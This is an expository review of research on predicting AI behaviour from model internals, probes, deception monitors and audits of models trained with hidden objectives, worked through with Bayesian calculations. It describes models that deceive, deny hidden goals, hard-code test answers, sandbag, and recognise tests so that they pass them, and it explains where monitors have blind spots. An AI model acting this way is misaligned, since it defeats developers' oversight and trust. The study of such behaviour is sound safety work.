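Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds that ignore causal role. One was confidence, the probability the model gives to its own output. The other was a probe trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from activations, such as those at the last position of the prompt. The table gives AUROCs for some of the altered prompts, with the best of four confidence scores in each case.

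| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, familiar to new | Confidence | Probe at last position | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities: another language | 90% to 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
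| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% to 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten alterations in the full study, and value probing was usually less accurate. On familiar prompts, however, the probe at the last position had done better than counterfactual simulation on prices (0.96 against 0.91) and on Harry Potter (0.94 against 0.92). An evaluator relying on those results would have chosen the probe for both tasks, but it did worse on the altered prompts.

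Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence depends on how much the alteration disturbs the model. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from a single country in the prompt. With cities from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With cities from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93, but confidence scored 0.74.

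### Networks that agree only on familiar inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* forecasts the behaviour of whole networks. The researchers trained 270 networks to classify strings of parentheses, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 networks for each combination, using different random starting weights and data orders. The training data fitted both the counting rule and the nesting rule.

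The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 new strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but did not nest properly. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 accepted a new string if it began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that few people would have listed as a candidate. This rule would have failed on the familiar strings, and the networks did not use it there.

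An attention head lets a transformer draw information from some positions in its input more than others. These networks produced their classification at the final position, so the researchers studied where each head attended from that position. In some networks, a head attended consistently more, or consistently less, to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones so far. The nesting rule depends on whether such positions exist, so the researchers guessed that networks with this kind of head would follow the rule.

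They checked this in the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the networks with such a head on familiar strings, 96% followed the nesting rule, and 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

The researchers also trained 79 larger transformers to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. The rules differ on "The dog that doesn't bark does bite", which should become "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?" The internal sign of the correct rule was an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the correct rule on new sentences. Of all the networks that followed the correct rule, 85% had such a head.

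### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Those percentages imply the following counts for the question-forming networks:

| | Follows the correct rule | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

The likelihood ratio of finding the head is

(45 / 53) / (14 / 26) = 0.85 / 0.54 = 1.6

Before looking inside, an evaluator who picks one of these networks at random should give it a 67% chance of following the correct rule. Finding the head raises this only to 76%. Not finding it has a likelihood ratio of 0.33 and lowers the chance to 40%. The 76% is high mainly because most of the networks followed the correct rule anyway. If finding the head had the same likelihood ratio in a population where only 20% of networks followed the rule, it would raise the chance only to 28%.

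The sign in the parenthesis networks is much stronger. The odds that a network with the head follows the nesting rule are 24 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 24 if half of the 180 networks follow that rule, and 12 if two thirds do.

Turning an AUROC into a likelihood ratio takes an extra assumption. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator flags every answer that scores below the midpoint between their peaks. With an AUROC of 0.93, the evaluator would flag 85% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.8. In the Suriname experiment, 28% of the answers were wrong, so a flag from counterfactual simulation would raise the probability of an error from 28% to 69%. The confidence score's AUROC of 0.74 gives a ratio of 2.1, so a flag from it would raise the probability to 45%.

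Huang and colleagues tested their predictors on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so an evaluator has to get the starting 28% from another source. The evaluator also needs labelled answers to new prompts to find the midpoint, because an AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, and a threshold set on familiar prompts may be wrong for new ones.

### Signs that predict without causing

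These calculations don't depend on whether the internal sign produces the behaviour. An attention pattern can be evidence about a network's rule without causing the network to follow it, just as Joe's cancer was evidence that he had smoked but did not cause him to smoke. Someone who wants to change the network, however, needs to know what causes its behaviour, as the doctors who suppressed premature heartbeats discovered.

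In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, researchers made every head in the parenthesis networks spread its attention evenly, which removed any attention pattern. Some networks had heads that, on the new strings, favoured positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. These networks then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads had helped to carry it out. Other networks had "sign-matching" heads, which favour such positions only when closing parentheses also outnumber opening ones at the end of the string. These networks followed the nesting rule more after the change. Sign-matching heads were a similarly good sign that a network followed the nesting rule, even though they had made it follow the rule less.

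That result comes from classifying heads by what they do on the new strings. When the researchers instead classified them by what they do on familiar strings, the only ones a forecaster would have, spreading the attention evenly tended to weaken nesting for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring the violating positions on new ones. In the question-forming networks, the same intervention made almost no difference, so the heads predicted the rule without measurably affecting it. The reversal shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but not that this is common.

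A forecaster who relies on a correlation still has to judge when it will break. The researchers trained predictors on some of the parenthesis networks and tested them on others, with these AUROCs:

| Predictor | Randomly chosen other networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
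| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For a network trained like the earlier ones, an evaluator would have predicted behaviour best from its training settings alone. When the combination of settings was new, the settings became nearly useless for prediction, while the internal signs lost only some of their predictive value.

Knowing why a sign accompanies a behaviour can help us decide whether to trust the sign in a new case. Suppose a sign appears in 70% of networks that follow a rule and 5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 14. Suppose also that a new training method has a 50% chance of breaking the link, in which case the sign appears in 40% of networks of both kinds. Averaging over the two possibilities, the probability of seeing the sign is 55% if a network follows the rule and 22.5% if it doesn't, so the ratio falls to 2.4. A causal account that ruled out the break would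 restore it to 14.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that causal features tend to carry over better to new prompts. If a model gets the right answer by computing a certain variable, failing to compute it should make errors more likely on any prompt where the model uses the same method. A feature that merely accompanied right answers on familiar prompts may not predict them on new ones. *Position* (2026) recommends testing any claim about a mechanism similarly, by checking whether it predicts behaviour when inputs change in ways that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

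Knowing that part of a model affects its answers is not enough to predict its behaviour, however. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. A component's causal role may also differ between familiar and new inputs. Spreading attention evenly in the parenthesis networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites another case, in which a feature linked to refusing requests in chats failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

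The two studies are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared features within one model, while the other researchers compared signs across many networks. Testing for causal influence seems to be a good way to choose which features to examine, but a feature that fails the test can still be useful for forecasting.

An experiment with larger models gives limited support for this. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied counterfactual simulation and value probing to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, yes or no, whether they were correct. The task was to predict when these judgements could be trusted, including for programs in a different programming language from those used to fit the predictor.

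For Qwen3-Coder, value probing had the highest AUROC when the language changed, 0.09 above the model's confidence and on average 0.04 above the best method that ignored causal role. The gain came from the part of the activations that the causal method had selected, not from rerunning the model with copied activations. But the lead over confidence had been 0.11 before the language changed, so the change did not make the causal method more useful relative to confidence. No method was clearly best for gpt-oss, and none reliably predicted either model's verdicts when the programs came from a different set of problems.

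### Giving behaviour an equal chance

A predictor that uses internals has to beat, or add to, what an evaluator could learn from outputs with similar effort. The only behavioural predictors Huang and colleagues tested were confidence scores. These need no training, whereas counterfactual simulation needs a hypothesis about the task, a search for the relevant activations and many runs per prompt. With the same number of runs, an evaluator could reword each question several times and check whether the answer changes, but Huang and colleagues did not test how well that works.

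Anyone who had a few of the new strings could have tested the parenthesis networks on them directly. The researchers needed no new strings to choose heads that track nesting as the sign, because they based the choice on what the heads seemed to do. The sign was meant to make testing on new strings unnecessary, but they still had to run those tests to learn how reliable it was.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a fairer test. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts, such as its age and colour. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to explain them falsely, and the rest learned no explanation. An automated agent saw ten decisions by one copy, inferred its rule and predicted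 90 others. Sometimes the agent also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

They also proved a limit on what such a tool can add. If the agent makes the best possible use of its information,

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

where I measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about a new decision for someone who already has the ten examples and any explanation. If the examples and the explanation screen off the tool's output from the new decision, I is zero and so is the gain. The limit is loose, however. A gain of up to five percentage points is possible with an I of only 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits.

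When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by three to five points. Other popular tools, including circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of these tools mainly reflected which facts were in the input and what values they had, not which ones affected the decision. The predicted cases were new but of the same kind as the ten examples, so the contest did not test how the tools would do on out-of-distribution inputs.

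An internal method can also look better than it is because researchers interpret the model's outputs poorly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answered yes when asked to judge validity, but whose preference for yes over no was stronger for valid items than for invalid ones. Its accuracy rose to 81% with a single new threshold on that preference and to 82% with four worked examples in the prompt, and neither change required access to the model's internals.

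Results on factual questions are similarly mixed. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), asking a model how probable its answer was gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, similar to the 0.91 to 0.97 from an internal measure. On questions about popular misconceptions, methods based on outputs scored only 0.44 to 0.64, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. The models repeated the misconceptions confidently, so their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The labelled examples used to train the probes may explain part of the gap, since a probe trained without labels scored from 0.54 to 0.85.

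How much a probe's accuracy shows also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted, before the model had written any of a program, whether the program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, against 0.66 for a prediction from prompt length, which is a weak baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a stronger one, a classifier based on eleven features of the model's written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. Adding a probe's score to this classifier improved the detection of wrong answers, so the probe contained some information that those features did not.

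These comparisons suggest that internals help most when a model's outputs are misleading, because the model is confidently wrong or explains itself falsely. Evaluators worry most about these cases. But the largest advantage depended on having many labelled answers. In *Pando*, where methods with and without access to internals had the same ten examples, the advantage was only a few points.

### Larger models and harder tasks

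It is unclear whether the advantage of looking inside a model grows or shrinks as models improve. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that in a model with 0.6 billion weights, the direction in the activations that determines the answer separated valid from invalid items only 75% as well as the best probe did. In a model with 4 billion weights, the two were indistinguishable. Similarly, Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models' choices are easier to predict from their other answers. But when Huang and colleagues tried larger models on the cities task, confidence scores did not become much better at predicting errors. They could not run counterfactual simulation on the largest model, which had 70 billion weights, because it took too much computation.

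*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harder test. Entrants receive an olympiad problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as new numbers, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. In early trials with one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 points. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to make the prediction, but they describe this as an assumption.

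In the smaller studies, researchers also knew what to look for. One team designed the parenthesis task so that only a few rules could fit, and Huang and colleagues used algorithms that others had already worked out. On the exam questions, where the only known mechanism was for choosing among lettered options, causal methods did no better than confidence on familiar prompts. The parenthesis networks had at most 153,000 weights each, and *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* warns that the roles of individual heads may be harder to isolate in larger models.

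The likelihood ratios for the small networks come from dozens or hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new inputs the researchers could check. The developer of a very large model has only a few comparable earlier models. If a sign appeared in all three earlier models that behaved well and in neither of the two that behaved badly, the observed ratio would be infinite. With a uniform prior on how often the sign appears in each group, the estimated probability of seeing it would be 4/5 for a model that behaves well and 1/4 for one that behaves badly, a ratio of only 3.2.

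## Detection and audit trials with a known answer

Developers have few earlier models whose behaviour they know, so researchers make test cases. They train a hidden trait into a model, or collect statements they can label honest or dishonest, and then count how often a detector or an investigator gets the answer right. An evaluator needs a test's recall (the share of real cases it detects) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags), and such trials can supply both.

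### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 1% that a model is deceiving its developers, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. After an alarm, the credence should be

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

or 15%. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive and 90 of those would set off the alarm, but so would 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. A clean result lowers the credence to about 0.1%, because only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass are deceptive.

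| Recall | False alarms | Credence after an alarm | Credence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 0.53% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

If recall is only 50%, an alarm loses less than half its strength as evidence, but a clean result leaves five times as much risk as before. Someone deciding whether to trust a model after a clean result therefore needs to know the recall, which is the harder number to measure.

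### Monitors that read text and monitors that read activations

The usual way to monitor a model is to have another language model read its text. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) examined what a probe adds to this. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study compared text monitors alone with text monitors combined with a probe. This is the right comparison for a Bayesian, since an evaluator who has already read the text should update only on what the activations add. The probes were trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and they often flagged fiction and role-play as deception.

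In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of monitor using probes trained on far more data, about 153,000 labelled conversations. They tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some runs, they had also told the agent to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "yes" and "no" as the agent's answers, and measured the difference between the probe's scores for the two.

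The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best text monitor, and 0.980 against 0.976 on another. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. When both kinds of monitor raised false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did. The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they saw the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step is also high. If false alarms occur independently, a harmless task of 50 steps will set off at least one about 40% of the time.

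A probe can beat a text monitor even when it gains little accuracy from access to the computation that produced the behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to judge whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original run, and others read activations from the same model as it processed a copy of the conversation that was paraphrased, reformatted or placed after an extra instruction. Monitors with access to the original run had an AUROC at most 0.014 higher than the best monitors that used copies. In one model, for example, the averages over five runs were 0.97 and 0.96, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The advantage appeared in every setting and was sometimes notably larger when paraphrasing the question changed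 the model's behaviour.

In that study, a monitor that let the same model reread a version of the conversation could therefore get most of the useful information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a reason to expect this: a monitor with access to internals can outperform one limited to the transcript only on questions the transcript does not settle.

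The same denial of a hidden goal can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the models did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, just above 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in this setting, so a detector may fail because of how it was built rather than because the model lacks the information.

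But a much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which the text does not show, but not to its activations.

Internal readings can also seem more informative than they are. Denamganaï studied a tool that translates a model's activations into an English explanation, using the tool's own scoring model in place of a human reader. The right explanation scored higher than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of it with one false claim, the right explanation scored higher only 60% of the time, with a standard error of 7 points. A higher score for one of two such explanations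 thus has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and 60% is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference.

### Audits of models with a hidden objective

In an audit, investigators are not told what to look for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) reports that the team that could use only the model's inputs and outputs failed.

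FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, cites this as evidence of the limits of methods that use only outputs, but the evidence is weak. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance it would be this team, so the likelihood ratio in favour of access mattering is at most 4. Teams also differ in skill, and greater access can include things other than activations, such as training data.

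Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admitted the behaviour when asked. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

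| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Starting many of the model's answers for it | No | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best conditions, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without this helper, those three methods did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind of training, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four points.

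One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with internal evidence from a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the tools that use only outputs did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

Sometimes the tool found the right clue and the agent did not use it. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. How useful an internal finding is to an evaluator depends partly on whether the investigator can work out which hypothesis it supports.

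These success rates are a form of recall, since every model had a hidden behaviour. To interpret an audit that finds nothing, the evaluator also has to know how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Suppose it did so 5% of the time, and the evaluator's credence that the model has a hidden behaviour was 1% before the audit. If the audit found nothing, the best tool's recall of 58% would lower that credence to 0.44%. For the models that were hardest to audit, where the average success rate across tools was 22%, it would fall only to 0.82%.

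Nobody knows which of these test models most resembles a model that developed a bad trait by accident. The researchers implanted the behaviours through narrow extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to find than traits that arise more diffusely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will also help with natural ones.

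### Blind spots in common

An evaluator who distrusts one clean result may run a second test. If both detectors have a recall of 90% and their errors are independent, a deceptive model will pass both only 1% of the time. That rises to 8.04% if 8% of deceptive models are of a kind that neither detector can recognise and the detectors miss the others independently, with each detector's overall recall still at 90%. The table assumes a prior of 1% and independent false alarms at a rate of 5%.

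| Clean results | Credence that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| One detector with 90% recall | 0.11% |
| Two with 90% recall and independent errors | 0.011% |
| Two with 90% recall and the shared blind spot | 0.090% |
| One with 90% recall and one with 50%, independent errors | 0.056% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the errors were independent would make the estimate in the third row eight times too low. The second result should be weighed by how probable it is given the first, because a model that has passed one test is more likely to be the kind that both tests miss. The last row shows that a much weaker detector can be the better addition if its errors are independent of the first detector's.

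Alarms have the same problem. One alarm raises the credence from 1% to 15%, and a second, independent alarm would raise it to 77%. If both probes react to fiction and always agree, the second alarm leaves the credence at 15%.

Deception probes are likely to fail on the same cases. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes of the kind described above on ten sets of examples. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative reached 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each set gave 0.80, which is optimistic because they chose after seeing the results. On one set, in which models contradicted facts they knew, the standard probe scored 0.37, meaning that it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Several probes trained in the standard way would probably all make that mistake.

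Part of the reason may be that models represent deception in many ways. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly took the direction that a probe used to detect deception, removed it from the model's activations, and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. A probe that depends on one direction could miss lies that show up mainly in the others.

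Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. With customers on the free plan, it behaved like an ordinary model. At a false alarm rate of 2%, a lie-detection probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers. Every lie detector might share this blind spot. If the prior probability of a hidden goal is 1%, a clean result with business customers lowers the probability to 0.06%, but a clean result with free customers leaves it at 1%, because an honest model is equally likely to pass.

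The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free customers may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is not a lie, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it, so adding more lie detectors would not help. An evaluator would have to test the model in the setting where the goal is active, or use evidence that does not depend on what the model believes at the time.

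### When nothing turns up

Suppose a model has the abilities that deception would require, such as recognising that it is being tested, yet repeated tests find no deception. Some AI safety researchers regard this as a reason for more suspicion. The obvious objection is that finding deception would also have been evidence of deception, and both possible results cannot point the same way. As in the example of rules A and B, the possible posteriors must average out to the prior, a rule called the conservation of expected evidence. For the detector with 90% recall, the weighted average is

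0.0585 × 15.4% + 0.9415 × 0.106% = 1%

where 0.0585 is the probability of an alarm.

The objection is correct if there are only two hypotheses, but the suspicion may concern a narrower one. Suppose a model is honest with probability 90%, a clumsy deceiver with probability 8% or a skilled deceiver with probability 2%. The test always catches the clumsy deceiver and never flags the other two. After a clean result:

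| Hypothesis | Before the test | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 97.8% |
| Clumsy deceiver | 8% | 0% |
| Skilled deceiver | 2% | 2.2% |

The probability of any kind of deception has fallen from 10% to 2.2%. The probability of skilled deception has risen slightly, because the test ruled out one of the alternative explanations. An evaluator who worries mainly about skilled deception can learn almost nothing from this test, even by repeating it.

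An absence of signs can be stronger evidence if an honest model should have shown some. Most abilities increase as models get larger. Suppose scores on a test of the abilities needed for deception rise with size and then drop in the largest model. Suppose also that a low score has probability 5% if that model is not hiding its abilities and 60% if it is. A low score would then raise the credence that it is hiding them from 1% to 11%. If a low score raises that credence, a high score must lower it, here to 0.4%. A high score would still be a concern, because it would show that the model has the abilities.

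The 5% and 60% figures need supporting evidence. Smaller models can provide some, because they are too weak to hide anything and so show how the scores should grow. Disrupting the largest model slightly and testing it again can provide more. Damage should not improve a model's abilities, so a higher score afterwards would suggest that it had been deliberately underperforming. Once a model is skilled enough, however, good behaviour is almost no evidence of honesty, as with Carlsmith's schemers. This is the main reason for wanting evidence from inside the model.

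### The shortage of labelled examples

To measure a detector's recall, researchers need cases they know to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody has the necessary examples of strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This is the kind of deception that could make behavioural tests worthless.

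They describe three problems with existing examples. First, behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any view about what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise have learned the response without any view about what Alice believes.

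Second, the model may be role-playing. In one widely used test, the model is cast as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but its answer included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

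Third, an instruction can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Gemini's false statements about its identity may therefore have been sincere.

Wrong labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labelled deceptive, but 80 are role-play and only 20 are strategic deception. A detector that catches 95% of the role-play and 40% of the strategic deception will have a measured recall of 84%. Suppose also that the detector has a 5% false alarm rate and an evaluator starts with a 1% credence in strategic deception. After a clean result, an evaluator who trusted the 84% figure would lower that credence to 0.17%. With the correct recall of 40%, it would fall only to 0.63%.

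Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem and think none is enough alone. Researchers can rely on cases where the model writes out its intention to deceive, but they can't use these cases to measure recall for deception it does not write out. They can train a false belief or hidden goal into a model, but then have to check that the training worked. They can also aim to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Hollinsworth and colleagues took the last approach, mostly using statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. This makes labelling much easier, but the denials to Bird Labs' free customers show that it can still be unclear what a model believes.

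A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they argue that nobody can check without examples of strategic lies, and that a developer would need such a check before taking a costly step like delaying a release. Even a few clear examples would leave considerable doubt. If a detector caught ten out of ten strategic lies, an evaluator who began with a uniform prior over its recall should expect a recall of 92%, with a 5% chance that it is below 76%.

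### One layer or the main defence

FAR.AI's Deception Team thinks methods that use a model's internals are more promising. They argue that a model could deny by reflex that it is misaligned, but it probably can't keep a false story consistent across many situations without representing the truth it is concealing. A probe might read that representation even if the outputs contain no evidence. To illustrate, they trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal.

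Some interpretability researchers have given up a stronger version of this view. They agree that a sufficiently capable deceiver could pass any test of its outputs, but point out that interpretability has serious problems even when a model is not trying to hide anything. Current tools describe activations with errors, and one network can have many overlapping features. These researchers think that neither output tests nor interpretability is likely to be highly reliable for systems far more capable than people, and that interpretability should be one imperfect layer among several.

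In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests, since FAR.AI's team also recommends using both kinds of monitor. It concedes that simple probes can read only some kinds of representation, may pick out the wrong one, and may generalise less well than monitors built on language models with broad knowledge of the world. In March 2026 the team called for experiments with much larger and more varied data, and Hollinsworth and colleagues, also from FAR.AI, ran such experiments later that year. Their results strengthen the case for using probes to monitor agents, but give less support to the stronger claim about hidden goals, because the models' own output probabilities revealed those goals about as accurately as the probes did.

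A probe can be worth adding to a text monitor even if it is the weaker detector. Evaluators gain most from a probe that catches the lies the monitor misses, so comparisons of the two should report how many lies got past both.

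## What developers infer from internals before release

In the audit trials, researchers had planted the hidden trait, so they knew the right answer. A developer has to decide whether to release a new model without knowing whether it has such a trait. Behavioural tests are the obvious way to check, but they provide much weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

### When a model recognises a test

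Suppose a model that would behave well in real use passes a test 98% of the time. A model that would behave badly also passes 98% of the time if it recognises the test, but only 30% if it doesn't. An evaluator starts with 10% credence that a particular model would behave badly, and the model passes.

| Chance that the model recognises the test | Chance that a badly behaved model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of good behaviour | Credence in bad behaviour after a pass |
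|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 64% | 1.5 | 6.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.07 | 9.4% |
| 100% | 98% | 1 | 10% |

Adding tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. If it has an independent 90% chance of recognising each one, ten passes would lower the credence to about 5%. If the same clue reveals that all ten are tests, ten passes provide little more evidence than one.

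Models recognise many tests. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its AUROC was 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Evaluators therefore can't measure recognition just by reading what a model writes.

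Recognising a test makes a pass less informative, but it doesn't by itself make bad behaviour more probable. Careful learner drivers know when they are taking a driving test, just as reckless ones do.

### What Anthropic found inside its models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is a separate assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic staff and a small group of customers began using in spring 2026. The update rates the risk that the model will act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

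In one experiment, researchers inhibited the representations in the model's activations that were linked to recognising tests, then repeated the behavioural tests. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, it should have behaved worse. It became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

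Anthropic used this result to judge whether test recognition had undermined its other findings, and rated that risk "low". It did not say how much the experiment contributed to this judgement. Its main reason was that staff had already used the model for real work under monitoring, and a model can't dismiss real work as a test if it has no reason to suspect a test. Anthropic also conceded that it had no direct evidence that inhibiting these representations would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests. It had not tried the method in its most realistic test settings either.

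Nine days after this assessment, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 despite a result it called moderately concerning. Inhibiting the same kind of representation in that model increased deception more sharply than in any earlier one. This makes the milder result for Mythos Preview somewhat more informative, because it shows that the experiment can produce unfavourable results.

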